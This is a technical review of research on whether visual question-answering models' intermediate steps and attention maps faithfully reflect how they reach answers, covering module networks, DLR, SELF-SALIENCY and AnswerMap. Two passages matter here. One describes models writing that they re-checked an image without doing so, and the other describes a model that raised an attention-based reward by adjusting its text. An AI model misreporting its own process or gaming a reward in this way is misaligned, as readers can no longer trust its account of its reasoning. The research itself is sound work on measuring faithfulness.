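*Systematic Generalization* (2018) tested MAC networks on questions about the relation between two objects. Results varied a lot between training runs, and in the successful runs each object's word had a cell that focused strongly on it. The researchers then fixed the attention by hand, assigning half of the cells to one word and half to the other. This version did worse than the successful runs, so the attention pattern accompanies success but is not enough to produce it.

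### Checking modules against their names

The layout of a module network is an explanation in words, such as "find the dogs, keep the black ones, count them." The explanation is faithful only if the modules do those things. Earlier researchers had mostly judged faithfulness from a few examples. In *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020) checked it systematically by having people mark what each module should have produced.

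They used two datasets. In NLVR2, a network receives two photographs and decides whether a sentence about them is true. In DROP, it answers questions about a passage, often by counting, sorting or calculating. People marked the correct intermediate outputs for 536 NLVR2 examples and 215 DROP questions.

For "All the dogs are black", the network should find the dogs and count them, filter out those that are not black, count again, and compare the two numbers. In one example, an ordinary module network correctly answered "false", but its *find* module had missed a dog. The first module had done both the finding and the filtering. Someone reading the program would have believed that the network had located every dog.

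The NLVR2 modules give each candidate box a probability of belonging to the output. Subramanian and colleagues counted a box as selected if its probability was above 0.5, and as correct if its overlap with a box drawn by a person was more than half of the total area the two covered. They computed F1 for each example and averaged the scores. The highest possible average was 0.89 because some objects had no suitable candidate box.

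DROP modules spread a total weight of 1 over the words of the passage. If people marked N stretches of text as the correct output, the score is

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\sum_{j\in\text{span }i}p_j$$

where p_j is the weight on word j. Lower is better. With one correct stretch, a weight of 0.8 on it gives a score of 0.22, and a weight of 0.01 gives 4.6. With several stretches, even a perfect module can't reach zero, since the weight has to be divided among them. For four, the best possible score is about 5.5. The scores are therefore more useful for comparing networks than for judging how good any one of them is.

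The ordinary module network had an accuracy of 71.2 percent on NLVR2, almost as high as the 71.7 percent of a similar network without modules, but its F1 for the intermediate outputs was only 0.11. A bad parser can't be the reason, because the researchers had given the network correct programs. In one case the *find* module produced meaningless probabilities for most boxes, and the *count* module still output the correct number, three.

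A module can pick the wrong box because it recognizes objects poorly, even if it is doing the job its name describes. In the best of their networks, *find* scored 0.71 for dogs but 0.05 for safety pins, which are rare in the data and hard to recognize. The measure can't distinguish poor recognition from a misleading name. But poor recognition can't be the main cause of the 0.11, since changes to the modules and their training raised the score to several times that.

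### Leaving each module only one job

The *count* module in the ordinary network received the image's vectors as well as the probabilities from earlier modules. It could therefore look for dogs itself, so training put little pressure on *find* to do so. Subramanian and colleagues tried a *count* module that only adds up the probabilities. This module can't take over another module's task, but it counts badly when boxes overlap, and it counts 20 boxes with a probability of 5 percent each as one object. A third version, which has fewer than 300 parameters, learns to ignore overlapping and unlikely boxes. It doesn't receive the image's vectors either.

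A transformer's vector for a word also carries information about the words around it, so a *find* module that receives the vector for "car" in "red car" may select only red cars and leave *filter* with nothing to do. For one sentence that mentioned eating, *find* selected none of the llamas in the picture, presumably because the vector it received represented llamas that were eating. To prevent this, Subramanian and colleagues removed the other words before computing the vector. They also trained *find* and *filter* in advance on images with labelled boxes.

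| Network on NLVR2 | Accuracy | F1 of intermediate outputs |
|---|---|---|
| *Count* sees the image | 71.2% | 0.11 |
| *Count* adds up probabilities | 68.4% | 0.28 |
| *Count* also handles overlaps | 69.6% | 0.28 |
| The same, with words out of context | 67.3% | 0.33 |
| The same, with advance training instead | 69.6% | 0.36 |
| The same, with both | 68.7% | 0.47 |

The full set of remedies lowered accuracy by 2.5 percentage points and raised F1 to 0.47, about half the maximum possible score. Training modules on human labels raises the same worry as training attention on marked regions. The restricted *count* module largely removes this worry, because it can use only the probabilities to count.

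On DROP, extra training for individual modules improved the faithfulness score from 11.2 to 6.5 (lower is better), and the F1 for the network's answers rose slightly, from 65.3 to 65.7. Removing the modules for sorting and comparing worsened the faithfulness score to 8.4. Without a module that picks the largest number, for example, *find* has to locate the longest touchdown by itself instead of locating all touchdowns.

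Another DROP module answered directly from the passage when the other modules could not handle a question. In networks trained without programs, removing this shortcut improved the faithfulness score from 9.5 to 6.9, where lower is better, but reduced the answer score from 63.5 to 60.8. The shortcut had helped accuracy partly by taking over work from the readable modules.

A network whose modules do their jobs more faithfully does not always cope better with new kinds of questions. On NLVR2, the least faithful network tended to do best. On DROP, however, the researchers trained a network on questions about maximums and "greater than", then tested it on minimums and "less than", and extra training for the modules raised its score from 32.3 to 78.3. This gain is large, but it comes from one carefully chosen split of the data.

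### Asking the sub-questions separately

Most networks have no modules to inspect, but any network that answers questions about images can also be tested on the intermediate questions, as Selvaraju, Tendulkar and colleagues (2020) did in *SQuINTing at VQA Models*. A network might answer that a banana is ripe enough to eat, then answer that the bananas in the same picture are mostly green. The first answer is correct, but it probably wasn't based on the bananas being yellow.

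The researchers collected about 238,000 sub-questions for questions that require some reasoning. People who saw the sub-questions and their answers, but not the picture, could answer 89.3 percent of the main questions, compared with 52 percent without the sub-questions. The sub-questions therefore contain most of the visual information a person would need, although there may be other ways to reach the answer.

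Selvaraju and colleagues tested Pythia, a leading system from 2018, on pairs of a main question and a sub-question.

| | Sub-question right | Sub-question wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Main question right | 50.05% | 19.73% |
| Main question wrong | 17.40% | 12.83% |

The sub-answer was wrong in 28.27 percent of the cases where the main answer was right (19.73 out of 69.78). Selvaraju and colleagues think a shortcut or a lucky guess is the more likely explanation. But in some cases the network may have judged ripeness from black spots, or used the colour correctly and failed to connect it with the word "yellow".

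They then trained the network to use similar attention for both questions, by minimizing

$$\text{MSE}(A_{main},A_{sub})+\lambda_1L_{main}+\lambda_2L_{sub}$$

The first term is the average squared difference between the two sets of attention weights. L_main is the error on the main question when the network uses the sub-question's attention, and L_sub is the error on the sub-question. Consistency, the share of correct main answers whose sub-answer is also correct, rose from 71.73 to 76.84 percent. But simply training on the sub-questions had already raised it to 76.20 percent. On a balanced set, which the researchers designed to keep a network from gaining consistency by exploiting common answers, the full method raised it only from 75.67 to 75.76 percent. Much of the gain may therefore come from learning which answers are common.

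The method also doesn't make the main answer depend on the sub-answer. In use, the network receives only the main question. Its maps match more closely because it was trained to make them match.

Newer models still show this inconsistency. *Be Consistent! Enhancing Robust Visual Reasoning in LVLMs with Consistency Constraints* (2026) describes a small vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, that denied that a picture contained more people than cars, then said that the number of people was greater. Checks like this show that two answers disagree, but not which one is wrong or why, as *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) notes. Consistent answers can also be wrong. In *Seeing and Solving Are Not Enough for Vision-Language Models* (2026), one model read the wrong values from a chart and gave a wrong answer that fitted them. Another read all the values correctly but still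 calculated the wrong answer.

### What replaced these designs

Module networks and MAC networks are now mainly of historical interest. Pandey and colleagues say module networks declined because task-specific modules require a lot of computation and perform poorly across different collections of questions. General vision-language models don't need a fixed set of modules or a program for each question.

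Later systems kept the idea of working through smaller questions. *Explain Before You Answer* (Ke, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) traces it through more than 100 studies since 2023. In the first of these systems, a language model broke a question into sub-questions, a vision-language model answered them, and the language model combined the answers. In systems such as VisProg and ViperGPT, a language model wrote a short program that called existing tools, such as object detectors. This resembles a module network with ready-made modules. An object detector was trained to detect objects, so its name should be a better guide to what it does than the name of a module that learned its job only from final answers. The weak point is now the language model, which may call the wrong tool or miss a bad result.

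In later systems, the model that plans the steps also sees the image. Many current vision-language models write out their reasoning before answering, and some inspect parts of the image as they reason. Ke and colleagues argue that intermediate outputs expose a model's decision path. Subramanian and colleagues' results give reason to test this claim for each system, especially where one model writes both the steps and the answer. Such a model can still attend to the whole image and the original question when it answers, so its design does not force the answer to depend on the steps.

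## When a model writes its own sub-questions, does it look at the image to answer them?

People had to infer a MAC network's sub-questions from its attention weights. Later models write theirs out as text, which is far easier to read, but a model can write about an image by drawing on its earlier text instead of the image.

*Co-VQA* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2022) describes an early system of this kind, built from three networks. A Questioner writes a yes/no sub-question, an Oracle answers it, and the Questioner uses the answer to write the next one. An Answerer then takes the sub-questions in order, uses each to update the image-region vectors through attention, and answers the original question. In one example, a version without sub-questions attended to only one of two dogs and answered "1". With the sub-question "Are there dogs?", the system attended to both and answered "2".

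Removing the sub-questions lowered accuracy from 67.26 to 66.55 percent, and shuffling them lowered it by only 0.11 points. The shuffling result means little, because only 18 percent of the questions had more than one sub-question to shuffle. A bigger problem is that, according to the published equations, the Answerer receives the sub-questions but not the Oracle's answers, which serve only as training targets. The Answerer could therefore count two dogs even if the Oracle answered that there were none.

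### Writing a premise and fetching visual vectors

Zhu, Cheng and Zhao (2026), in *Decompose, Look, and Reason*, connect the written step to the image more directly. Their system, DLR, adds a small attention module called the visual grounder to the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. It answers a question as follows:

1. The model writes a premise, which is a sub-question or statement that someone would have to check against the image, such as that a third line crosses two parallel ones.
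2. The grounder takes the model's vector at the end of the premise and uses it to adjust 32 learned queries. These queries attend to the image and produce 32 visual vectors.
3. The system inserts the visual vectors after the premise, and the model writes a rationale, a passage describing the relevant details.
4. The model writes another premise or gives its final answer.

The grounder therefore gives each premise its own attention map, so nobody has to choose among the thousands of maps in the main model. In one example, the question was which colour dominates a room. The unmodified model answered "blue" because of a large mural, while DLR answered "white", the colour of the walls, chairs and table.

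### Three stages of training

In the first stage, Zhu and colleagues trained only the grounder, on about 444,000 questions and answers about images. They averaged its output vectors and rescaled the average to length 1, giving z_i for question i. They did the same with the main model's vector for the correct answer, giving h_i. Training minimizes

$$-\log\frac{\exp(z_i\cdot h_i/\tau)}{\sum_j\exp(z_i\cdot h_j/\tau)}$$

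together with a matching term that starts from the answers. The constant τ is 0.07, and the sum runs over all the answers in the batch. The loss is small when the grounder's output points towards the right answer and away from the others. This teaches the grounder to produce vectors that resemble the answer, whatever their source. Since the grounder also receives the question, it could learn to produce something close to "yellow" for a banana without using the picture.

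The second stage used 200,000 existing examples of written reasoning, in which a language model had marked the premises and rationales. The main model learned to write in this format, and the grounder learned from the effect of its vectors on the text that followed. The rationales were written before the grounder existed, so they can't have described what it attended to.

The third stage was reinforcement learning, in which the system tries each question several times and training favours the better attempts. To let the grounder explore, Zhu and colleagues added random noise to the direction of its vectors and rescaled them to length 1. The reward for an attempt is

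$$r=R_{outcome}+0.1\cdot\mathbb{1}[R_{outcome}>0]\cdot e^{-\text{KL}(A_{oracle}\,\|\,A_{latent})}$$

R_outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The last factor rewards focused attention by comparing the grounder's map, A_latent, with a map that SigLIP, a separate image-and-text model, produces for the same premise. A perfect match adds 0.1, and a divergence of 1 adds about 0.04. A wrong answer gets no reward even if the map is good, because the researchers did not want to reinforce attention that led to a mistake.

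Training then subtracts the average reward of the four attempts at a question from each attempt's reward. If three attempts are correct, with divergences of 0, 1 and 2, and one is wrong, the results are about 0.31, 0.25, 0.23 and −0.79. Correctness matters most in this example, but if all four attempts are correct, their results differ only because of the quality of their maps.

DLR scored 83.8 percent on V\*, the benchmark of small details in large photographs, compared with 79.6 percent for the unmodified model, a difference of eight questions out of 191. Without the focus reward, DLR scored 82.6 percent on V\*, but its score on MathVista, a test of mathematical reasoning about images, fell from 82.7 to 66.5 percent. Oddly, such a small reward matters far more for mathematics than for finding details. This may be because training varies a lot from run to run, and Zhu and colleagues do not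 report repeated runs.

### Masking what the grounder attends to

Zhu and colleagues then ran a deletion test on V\*. They masked the image regions with the highest grounder attention and compared the result with that of masking the same number of random regions.

| Image given to DLR | Accuracy on V\* |
|---|---|
| Full image | 83.8% |
| Random regions masked | 77.7% |
| Attended regions masked | 36.5% |

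This is strong evidence that the grounder finds the part of the image needed to answer the question. An accuracy of 36.5 percent is about what a model gets with no useful view of the image. *Reason Through the Latent!* (Park, Jung and Kang, 2026) measured 35.6 percent on V\* for a related model, LVR, when the image could affect its answer only through its inserted vectors.

Random masking is an easy baseline to beat, though, because the relevant objects in V\* are tiny. A random mask will usually miss them, while any method that can locate them will do well. Masking the regions that SigLIP highlights would have been a harder comparison, since the grounder learned to imitate SigLIP's maps.

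The test also can't show whether the main model uses the grounder's vectors. The main model receives the whole image as ordinary tokens and can attend to them while it writes the rationale and the answer. Masking a region hides it from both the grounder and the main model, so accuracy would still collapse when the mask covered the object in question, even if the main model didn't use any of the 32 inserted vectors.

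### Replacing the inserted vectors

A better test of the vectors is to replace them while leaving the image intact. Viveiros, Gonçalves and colleagues did this in *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?* (2026) with four models that insert visual vectors into their reasoning, not including DLR. They replaced the vectors with zeros, random noise or vectors from an unrelated picture, or left them out. On V\* and another benchmark, every model had at least one substitution that kept its accuracy within two percentage points of the original.

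They suspected that the models had no reason to use the vectors. In most of the training data, the vectors encode a cropped part of the picture, which the model can already see. To test this, they retrained one of the models, LanteRn, on pictures with the relevant region masked, so that only the inserted vectors carried the missing information.

| Inserted vectors | Accuracy, ordinary pictures | Accuracy, masked pictures |
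|---|---|---|
| From the relevant region | 79% | 75% |
| From an unrelated picture | 78% | 61% |
| Random noise | 79% | 59% |

So a model can learn to depend on inserted vectors when it has no other source, but tends to bypass them otherwise. Park, Jung and Kang reached a similar conclusion and designed a model whose answer can draw on the image only through one set of repeatedly updated vectors. It still scored 81.2 percent on V\*. Removing the route around the intermediate step also made module networks more faithful.

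DLR may use its vectors more than those four models do, because it computes new ones for each premise and trains them directly with rewards. When Zhu and colleagues removed the part of the training objective that rewards good vectors, the MathVista score fell to 57.1 percent. But the unmodified model, which had no inserted vectors, scored 79.2 percent, so the drop may reflect damage from training more than the loss of useful visual information. The vectors may also become too alike to carry much information. *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space* (2026) reports that the inserted vectors in three other models grew more similar as the reasoning went on.

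### Attending to the right place and describing it wrongly

Even if a model uses what it attends to, its written steps may not match what it attended to. *SPD-Faith Bench* (Lv, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 3,000 pairs of photographs that differ only by one to five edits, each of which recolours, removes or moves an object. In one pair, the attention map highlighted the food that differed between the pictures, but the model wrote that the pictures were identical. In other cases, the model did not attend to the changed region and apparently guessed.

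The food example does not definitively prove that the model ignored valid visual signals, although Lv and colleagues say it does. The vectors at the highlighted positions may not have distinguished one dish from another, and later layers may not have compared the two pictures. The researchers also present such cases as examples, without counting how often they occur.

Their scores are easy to misread too. GLM-4.5V, the strongest of 12 models on both measures, scored 92.5 for detecting differences and 58.3 for faithful reasoning, which the researchers describe as "seeing but lying". But the detection score is

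$$\max\left(0,\ 1-\frac{|n-m|}{m}\right)$$

where m is the true number of differences and n is the number the model reports. A model that reports three differences when there are three gets full marks even if it has not found any of them. The reasoning score is the share of the described differences that another model, GPT-4o, judges to be real. It measures whether the text is right about the pictures, not whether it is faithful. A model that mistakes a red cup for an orange one, and writes "orange", has described its mistake faithfully.

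Lv and colleagues also found that attention to the image declined as Qwen2.5-VL wrote more of its reasoning. Some decline is expected, because each new word competes with the image for attention.

### Announcing a second look

Models often write that they will check the image again. In *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models do this. They let a model reason about one picture and added a sentence such as "Wait, let me check the image again" to its reasoning. They then swapped in a very similar picture with a different correct answer and let the model continue. In a second version, a user asked the model to re-examine the image after the swap.

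The tests used 800 pairs of pictures, and all 15 models lost accuracy when they continued from the added sentence. The table gives the results for two sizes of Qwen3-VL. The "Thinking" versions specialize in long written reasoning.

| Model | No swap | Swap after the model's "check" sentence | Swap with a user's request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B Instruct | 69.1% | 46.6% | 58.2% |
| 8B Thinking | 76.0% | 36.6% | 67.5% |
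| 235B Instruct | 81.1% | 61.3% | 77.9% |
| 235B Thinking | 88.8% | 34.1% | 85.4% |

The 235B Thinking model could evidently read the new picture, since it did so when a user asked. After its own "check" sentence, it mostly continued from what it had written about the old picture. Accuracy fell as the researchers kept more of that earlier reasoning. The added sentence was natural for these models, since at least 93 percent of the Thinking models' answers contained similar phrases anyway. Swapping the picture at one of those phrases instead gave almost the same accuracy, about 35 percent for both model sizes.

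Shi and colleagues attribute the failure to too little attention to the image. In layer 21 of the 8B Thinking model, attention to the image roughly doubled after the "check" sentence but more than tripled after a user's request. When they doubled the attention weights on the image tokens in every layer and head, the model's accuracy after a swap rose from 36.6 to 54.8 percent, which is good evidence that too little attention to the image is part of the cause.

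It can't be the whole cause, because the change recovered less than half of the lost accuracy. In layer 57 of the 235B Thinking model, attention to the image ended up almost equal after the "check" sentence and after the user's request (1.20 and 1.21 on the study's scale), yet accuracy was 34.1 percent after the sentence and 85.4 percent after the request. A user's request also suggests that the first answer may be wrong, which could make the model rely less on its earlier text.

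An image does not normally change while a model reasons about it, so a model that read it correctly the first time loses nothing by not looking again. But if the model writes that it checked the image when it did not, readers may trust its answer more than they should.

### Training attention and text to agree

Berger, Chechik and Dalal (2026), in *Look Where You Say You're Looking*, tried to make a model attend to the things it writes about. Their method, SELF-SALIENCY, divides the model's reasoning into steps and keeps those that describe the image, such as "there is a red car on the left". A separate program draws boxes around the objects that each step mentions. The step's score is

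$$\phi(s)=\frac{\text{average attention inside the boxes}}{\text{highest attention on any image patch}}$$

and reinforcement learning rewards high scores along with correct answers. The attention comes from only two heads in layer 22 of Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct. Berger and colleagues chose these heads because their scores had the strongest correlation with correct answers. Unlike DLR's focus reward, this one also pays for agreement when the answer is wrong.

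The model trained with the attention reward averaged 64.3 percent across 25 benchmarks, compared with 63.5 percent after the same training without it. Basing the boxes on the question instead of the model's reasoning gave 63.3 percent, so the modest gain seems to depend on using the model's own text.

A model can raise its score by changing either its attention or its text. If a step mentions a cup, and the average attention on the cup is a tenth of the highest value in the image, the score is 0.1. If the step mentions the whole table instead, and the average attention on the table is three tenths of the highest value, the score is 0.3, even though the attention hasn't changed.

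Berger and colleagues compared the model before and after this training to find out whether its text or its attention had changed. Its reasoning had shrunk from an average of 230 tokens to about 150, and its steps referred to larger regions. They then ran both versions on identical reasoning texts, so that only attention could differ. In the two rewarded heads, the share of image attention inside the boxes was 0.462 both before and after training. Across all heads in layer 22, it rose only from 0.612 to 0.621, so the model had mainly adapted its text to its existing attention.

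The score can also rise if the highest attention value falls. Before training, the two heads put a lot of attention on the corners of the image, and training moved most of it to other parts of the border rather than to the objects. When Berger and colleagues divided by the average attention instead of the highest value, the benchmark average was 63.2 percent, no better than without the reward. Part of the benefit may therefore come from weakening attention sinks in the corners.

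### Is the text reporting on attention, or attention on the text?

SELF-SALIENCY training rewards a model for writing about places where two of its heads already attended, so the text is closer to a report on the model's attention. The attention map is therefore no longer independent evidence for the text, though people usually use it as a check, for example by seeing whether it highlights the car when the model mentions a red car.

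In DLR, the written premise comes first and helps determine where the grounder attends. The grounder's map therefore records how the grounder responded to the premise, and the rationale that follows may or may not depend on what the grounder found. A "check" sentence in Shi and colleagues' experiment also comes before the attention it announces, but it affects that attention much less than the premise does in DLR.

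In an ordinary vision-language model, attention and text influence each other. Attention at one position helps determine the next word, and that word then affects the queries that set the next attention weights. Gandikota and Bau's comic-strip experiment showed that attention can influence what the model writes, but Berger and colleagues did not run a similar test on their two heads. Such a test would involve changing those heads' attention in the trained model and checking whether the model then wrote about different objects. The result would show whether the model's text follows the heads' attention in each picture or has only become vague enough to match it more often.

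## Do attention maps show what current vision-language models relied on?

An attention map can accurately show where a model attended without showing which part of the picture its answer depended on. Four recent studies tested the connection between the two, and their results seem to conflict. In *Seeing but Not Believing* (2025), Liu, Chen and colleagues found that models attended to the right evidence even when they answered wrongly. In *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models*, Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026) found almost no correlation between how sharp the attention map was and whether the answer was correct. *AnswerMap* (2026), which proposes a different kind of map, reports that hiding the region marked by attention changed few answers. But in *Measuring Cross-Modal Synergy*, Ky, Ghamizi and Cordy (2026) ranked attention-based methods above explainers designed for vision-language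 models.

The studies asked different questions and read attention in different ways, so most of these results are compatible.

| Study | Question | Reading of attention |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Does attention fall on the evidence? | Deep layers, averaged over heads |
| Mann and colleagues | Does a sharp map go with a right answer? | Each layer, averaged over heads and answer words |
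| *AnswerMap* | Does the answer need the marked region? | One layer, or rollout |
| Ky and colleagues | Do the marked words and patches work together? | Rollout and relevance propagation |

### Attention on the evidence behind a wrong answer

A model that misreports the total on a receipt may have missed the number, or may have found it and then made a mistake. To distinguish these cases, Liu and colleagues used VisualCOT, a set of questions about images on which people have marked the region containing the evidence. In each layer, they compared the attention on evidence patches with the attention on other patches, separately for right and wrong answers.

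In the deeper layers, image patches containing the evidence received much more attention than other patches, even when the answer was wrong. The first layer spread its attention almost evenly over the picture, layers 6 to 11 gave it little attention, and layers 16 to 26 concentrated on small regions that matched the evidence. In one error, the model attended to the right place but connected "logitech" with "nano receiver", probably because the terms often occur together in training text.

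High attention to image patches shows that the model mixed in their values, but those values may not have represented the letters or digits correctly. So "sees" is a strong word in Liu and colleagues' claim that the model sees the evidence but does not believe it. The same doubt applies to Lv and colleagues' example of the two food pictures.

The second part of the study used attention to help the model:

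1. On about 100 marked examples, find the 10 percent of layers whose attention best separates evidence patches from the rest.
2. For a new question, average the attention of those layers over the picture.
3. If a patch has more than ten times the weight of every neighbour, replace its weight with the neighbours' average. Then blur the map.
4. Darken the picture where the map is low, and ask the question again.

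The darkening multiplies each pixel by α + (1 − α)e, where e is the map's value at that pixel and α is 0.5. A pixel keeps its full brightness where the map's value is 1 and loses half of it where the value is 0.

Liu and colleagues tested eight models on questions about text in documents, receipts, infographics and photographs. The share of exactly correct answers rose by 3.6 to 11.1 percentage points, with an average of 5.7. Telling the models in words to attend to the evidence added only 0.1 points on average.

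These gains suggest that the models could have used the evidence in the picture the first time, but half of the gains are poor evidence about the models' own attention. A memory problem prevented the researchers from extracting attention from the four LLaVA-NeXT and InternVL3.5 models, so they used maps from Qwen2.5-VL instead. The average gain was 5.8 points with borrowed maps and 5.5 points for the four models that used their own. A map from another model can't show that LLaVA-NeXT had found the evidence. Highlighting may help simply because the map points to the right place and dims distracting parts of the picture. Highlighting a random region would have helped to separate these effects, but none of the four rival methods does this.

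The study is more informative about which layers to read. The table gives the AUC, which here is the chance that an evidence patch has more weight than a non-evidence patch. A random map would be expected to score 50 percent.

| Layers used | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-32B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 59.4% | 51.3% | 55.4% |
| All | 68.5% | 57.0% | 61.8% |
| Second half | 79.5% | 67.6% | 68.1% |
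| Chosen on marked examples | 85.2% | 79.1% | 81.2% |

Averaging all the layers of the 32-billion-parameter model gives a map only slightly better than chance, and someone who saw it might conclude that the model had not found the evidence. *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision* showed through examples that the choice of heads matters in the same way.

### Sharp maps and correct answers

People tend to trust an answer more when the attention map has one tight bright spot on the object being asked about. Mann and colleagues tested whether such maps correlate with correct answers in LLaVA-1.5-7B, PaliGemma-3B and Qwen2-VL-7B. Their main set had 3,090 items: 1,000 questions about whether an object was present, 90 open-ended questions, and 2,000 on counting and spatial relations. Mann, Xia and colleagues (2026) report the same experiments in *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks*. They acknowledge that earlier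 work showed attention can be unfaithful, and present the comparison across model families as their contribution.

For each layer, the researchers averaged attention over heads and answer words and rescaled it to sum to 1 over the picture. They then measured its spread with the entropy

$$H=-\sum_s m_s\log m_s$$

where m_s is the share of patch s. With four patches, equal shares give 1.39, while shares of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give 0.17. They also took the patches that held the top 30 percent of the attention and counted how many separate clusters these formed.

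The number of clusters had a correlation of 0.001 with correctness (95 percent confidence interval −0.034 to 0.036), and entropy had a correlation of −0.012. In one example, PaliGemma was asked whether a dog was wearing a collar. Its attention formed a single tight cluster, but it wrongly answered "no".

Neither measure depends on where the evidence is in the image. A map with nearly all its weight on one patch of empty sky would count as perfectly focused. This is a realistic problem because Kang and colleagues found attention sinks among background patches in LLaVA-1.5-7B. Sinks may also partly explain why LLaVA's attention to the picture sharpened abruptly at layer 2 and then changed little for about 28 layers. Mann and colleagues interpret this pattern as the model locking onto visual features too early, but a few sinks would lower the entropy in the same way even if the model had selected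 no useful features.

So the near-zero correlation does not contradict Liu and colleagues, who measured where attention falls, not how sharply it is focused. If attention falls on the relevant evidence even when the model answers wrongly, a well-placed map, like a sharp one, is weak grounds for trusting an answer.

Attention contains some information about correctness, though not in a form that a person could see on a map. The best combination of attention features explained 8.0 percent of the variation in PaliGemma's correctness (a correlation of about 0.28), but less than 1 percent for the other two models. A classifier trained on attention from all 32 layers of LLaVA reached an AUC of 0.725. A classifier given the model's internal vector from a single layer reached 0.956 for LLaVA and 0.971 for Qwen2-VL on the questions about objects, but only 0.738 for PaliGemma. Sampling ten answers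 and measuring how often they agreed gave an AUC between 0.78 and 0.81 for all three models.

Mann and colleagues also used the logit lens, which applies a model's output layer to the vectors of earlier layers, to find where the correct word starts to score higher than the alternatives. In LLaVA, this happened around layer 21. Feed-forward layers supplied 82 percent of the growth of the correct word's lead at the peak, compared with 68 percent in Qwen2-VL and 48 percent in PaliGemma. Attention maps leave out feed-forward layers, so a model could draw information from the right patches and still produce the wrong word in a step the maps don't show. This is a plausible mechanism for the errors Liu and colleagues reported.

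The researchers then masked the 30 percent of patches with the most attention. Accuracy fell by 8.2 points for LLaVA and 11.3 points for PaliGemma. They conclude that attention is necessary for extracting visual features, even though its shape doesn't predict whether an answer is correct. But masking any 30 percent of a picture may hide something needed to answer the question, so these drops mean little without knowing how much accuracy falls when the same number of patches is masked at random.

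### Hiding the region that a map marks

*AnswerMap* includes that comparison. Its main experiments used Qwen3-VL-4B on questions from TextVQA, which covers writing in photographs, and GQA, which covers objects and their relations. The researchers divided each picture into 64 cells, greyed out the 8 cells that ranked highest on a map, and asked the question again. They counted how many of the originally correct answers changed.

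| Region hidden | TextVQA | GQA |
|---|---|---|
| *AnswerMap*'s own map | 53.4% | 22.4% |
| Occlusion | 48.8% | 18.2% |
| Relevance from attention and gradients | 36.8% | 17.1% |
| Token activation map (TAM) | 33.2% | 8.8% |
| Attention, best layer | 18.8% | 3.0% |
| Attention, last layer | 18.3% | 4.2% |
| Attention rollout | 9.5% | 3.4% |
| Random cells | 8.2% | 4.5% |

Occlusion greys out one cell at a time and records the effect on the answer. TAM measures how strongly each image token's vector activates a word the model generated.

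On TextVQA, plain attention did better than random cells but far worse than most of the alternatives. On GQA it did no better than random, since the two differed by only 1.5 points, or at most 12 of 800 questions. The "best" layer was the one that best located described objects in a separate collection, so another layer might have worked better on TextVQA.

On TextVQA, hiding the region *AnswerMap* marked changed 53.4 percent of the correct answers, while hiding the region attention marked changed 18.8 percent. Redundancy can't explain attention's low score, because most answers did change when the researchers hid *AnswerMap*'s region. At least 34.6 percent of the correct answers (53.4 minus 18.8) changed when they hid that region but not when they hid attention's, so for those questions the attention map missed something the model needed.

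*AnswerMap* builds its own map by questioning the model about pieces of the picture. It cuts the picture into eight horizontal strips and eight vertical ones, shows the model each strip alone, and asks whether it contains what the question is about. If p_i is the probability of "yes" for row i and p_j the probability for column j, the value of the cell where they cross is

$$M_{ij}=p_i^{\text{row}}\,p_j^{\text{col}}$$

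If a truck is in a row with a probability of 0.9 and a column with a probability of 0.8, the cell where they cross gets 0.72. A cell in the same column but in a row with a probability of 0.1 gets 0.08. The method needs 16 queries and no access to the model's weights, so it works on closed models. If the picture contains two matching objects in different rows and columns, the map also marks the two empty cells where one object's row crosses the other's column.

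This map comes from 16 new runs in which the model never sees the whole picture, not from the run that produced the answer. Greying out the words on a shop sign would change the answer to a question about the sign no matter what method located them, so an accurate text detector should do well on the same test. The 53.4 percent figure is strong evidence that *AnswerMap* finds what the question requires, but weaker evidence about how the model found it. The masking test by Zhu and colleagues has the same limitation.

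A further test used yes/no questions about whether an object was present. The model answered "yes" 4,006 times, 223 of them wrongly. Hiding the region the map marked reversed 41.0 percent of the correct "yes" answers and 69.5 percent of the false ones, compared with 1.4 and 11.2 percent for random regions. These results suggest that most of the false answers depended on a particular region, perhaps one containing something the model mistook for the object. A map can therefore correctly identify what an answer depended on even when the model has misread what is there. The researchers conclude instead that a false claim has no anchor in the picture, since the map's highest value was usually lower for absent objects.

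Other studies suggest that plain attention doesn't always fail. *Attention-Guided Saliency Maps for Interpreting Visualization Literacy in VLMs* (Hutchinson, Mehdaoui and Madhyastha, 2026) adds up attention over all heads and layers for charts and graphs, and reports that the resulting map passed a deletion test. Liu and colleagues found that averaging attention this way located evidence poorly, so its usefulness may depend on the model and the kind of picture.

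Attention's faithfulness may also vary from one input to the next. *AnswerMap* attributes this finding to Song, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Visual attention faithfulness in vision-language models is heterogeneous*. They often found that no single attended region was necessary, possibly because the evidence was redundant.

### When the question gives the answer away

The words of a question can also make part of the picture redundant, which is a problem for deletion tests. Ky and colleagues show this with the question "Is there a tennis racket?" They treated a hand-drawn box around the racket as a perfect explanation and deleted the patches inside it. The model's confidence hardly changed, so the perfect explanation failed by the usual standard.

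They attribute such results to models being able to answer from the text alone. A model could also infer the answer from something elsewhere in the picture, such as a tennis court. In either case, an image-only deletion test can't show whether the map is wrong or correctly marks evidence that the model used but didn't need.

Their alternative measures how much the marked patches and marked words achieve together beyond what each achieves alone. Let f be the model's confidence in its answer, and let I_k and T_k be the share k of patches and words that an explanation ranks highest. The symbol ∅ stands for a blurred or blank picture, or for masked text. The joint effect is

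$$\Delta_k=f(I_k,T_k)-f(I_k,\varnothing)-f(\varnothing,T_k)+f(\varnothing,\varnothing)$$

A matching formula starts from the complete picture and question and removes the marked parts:

$$\Delta'_k=f(I\setminus I_k,T\setminus T_k)-f(I\setminus I_k,T)-f(I,T\setminus T_k)+f(I,T)$$

The final score is the average of the two, taken over all values of k. These made-up confidences show how the first formula behaves:

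| Situation | Neither | Patches only | Words only | Both | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model needs both | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| The words are enough | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.00 |
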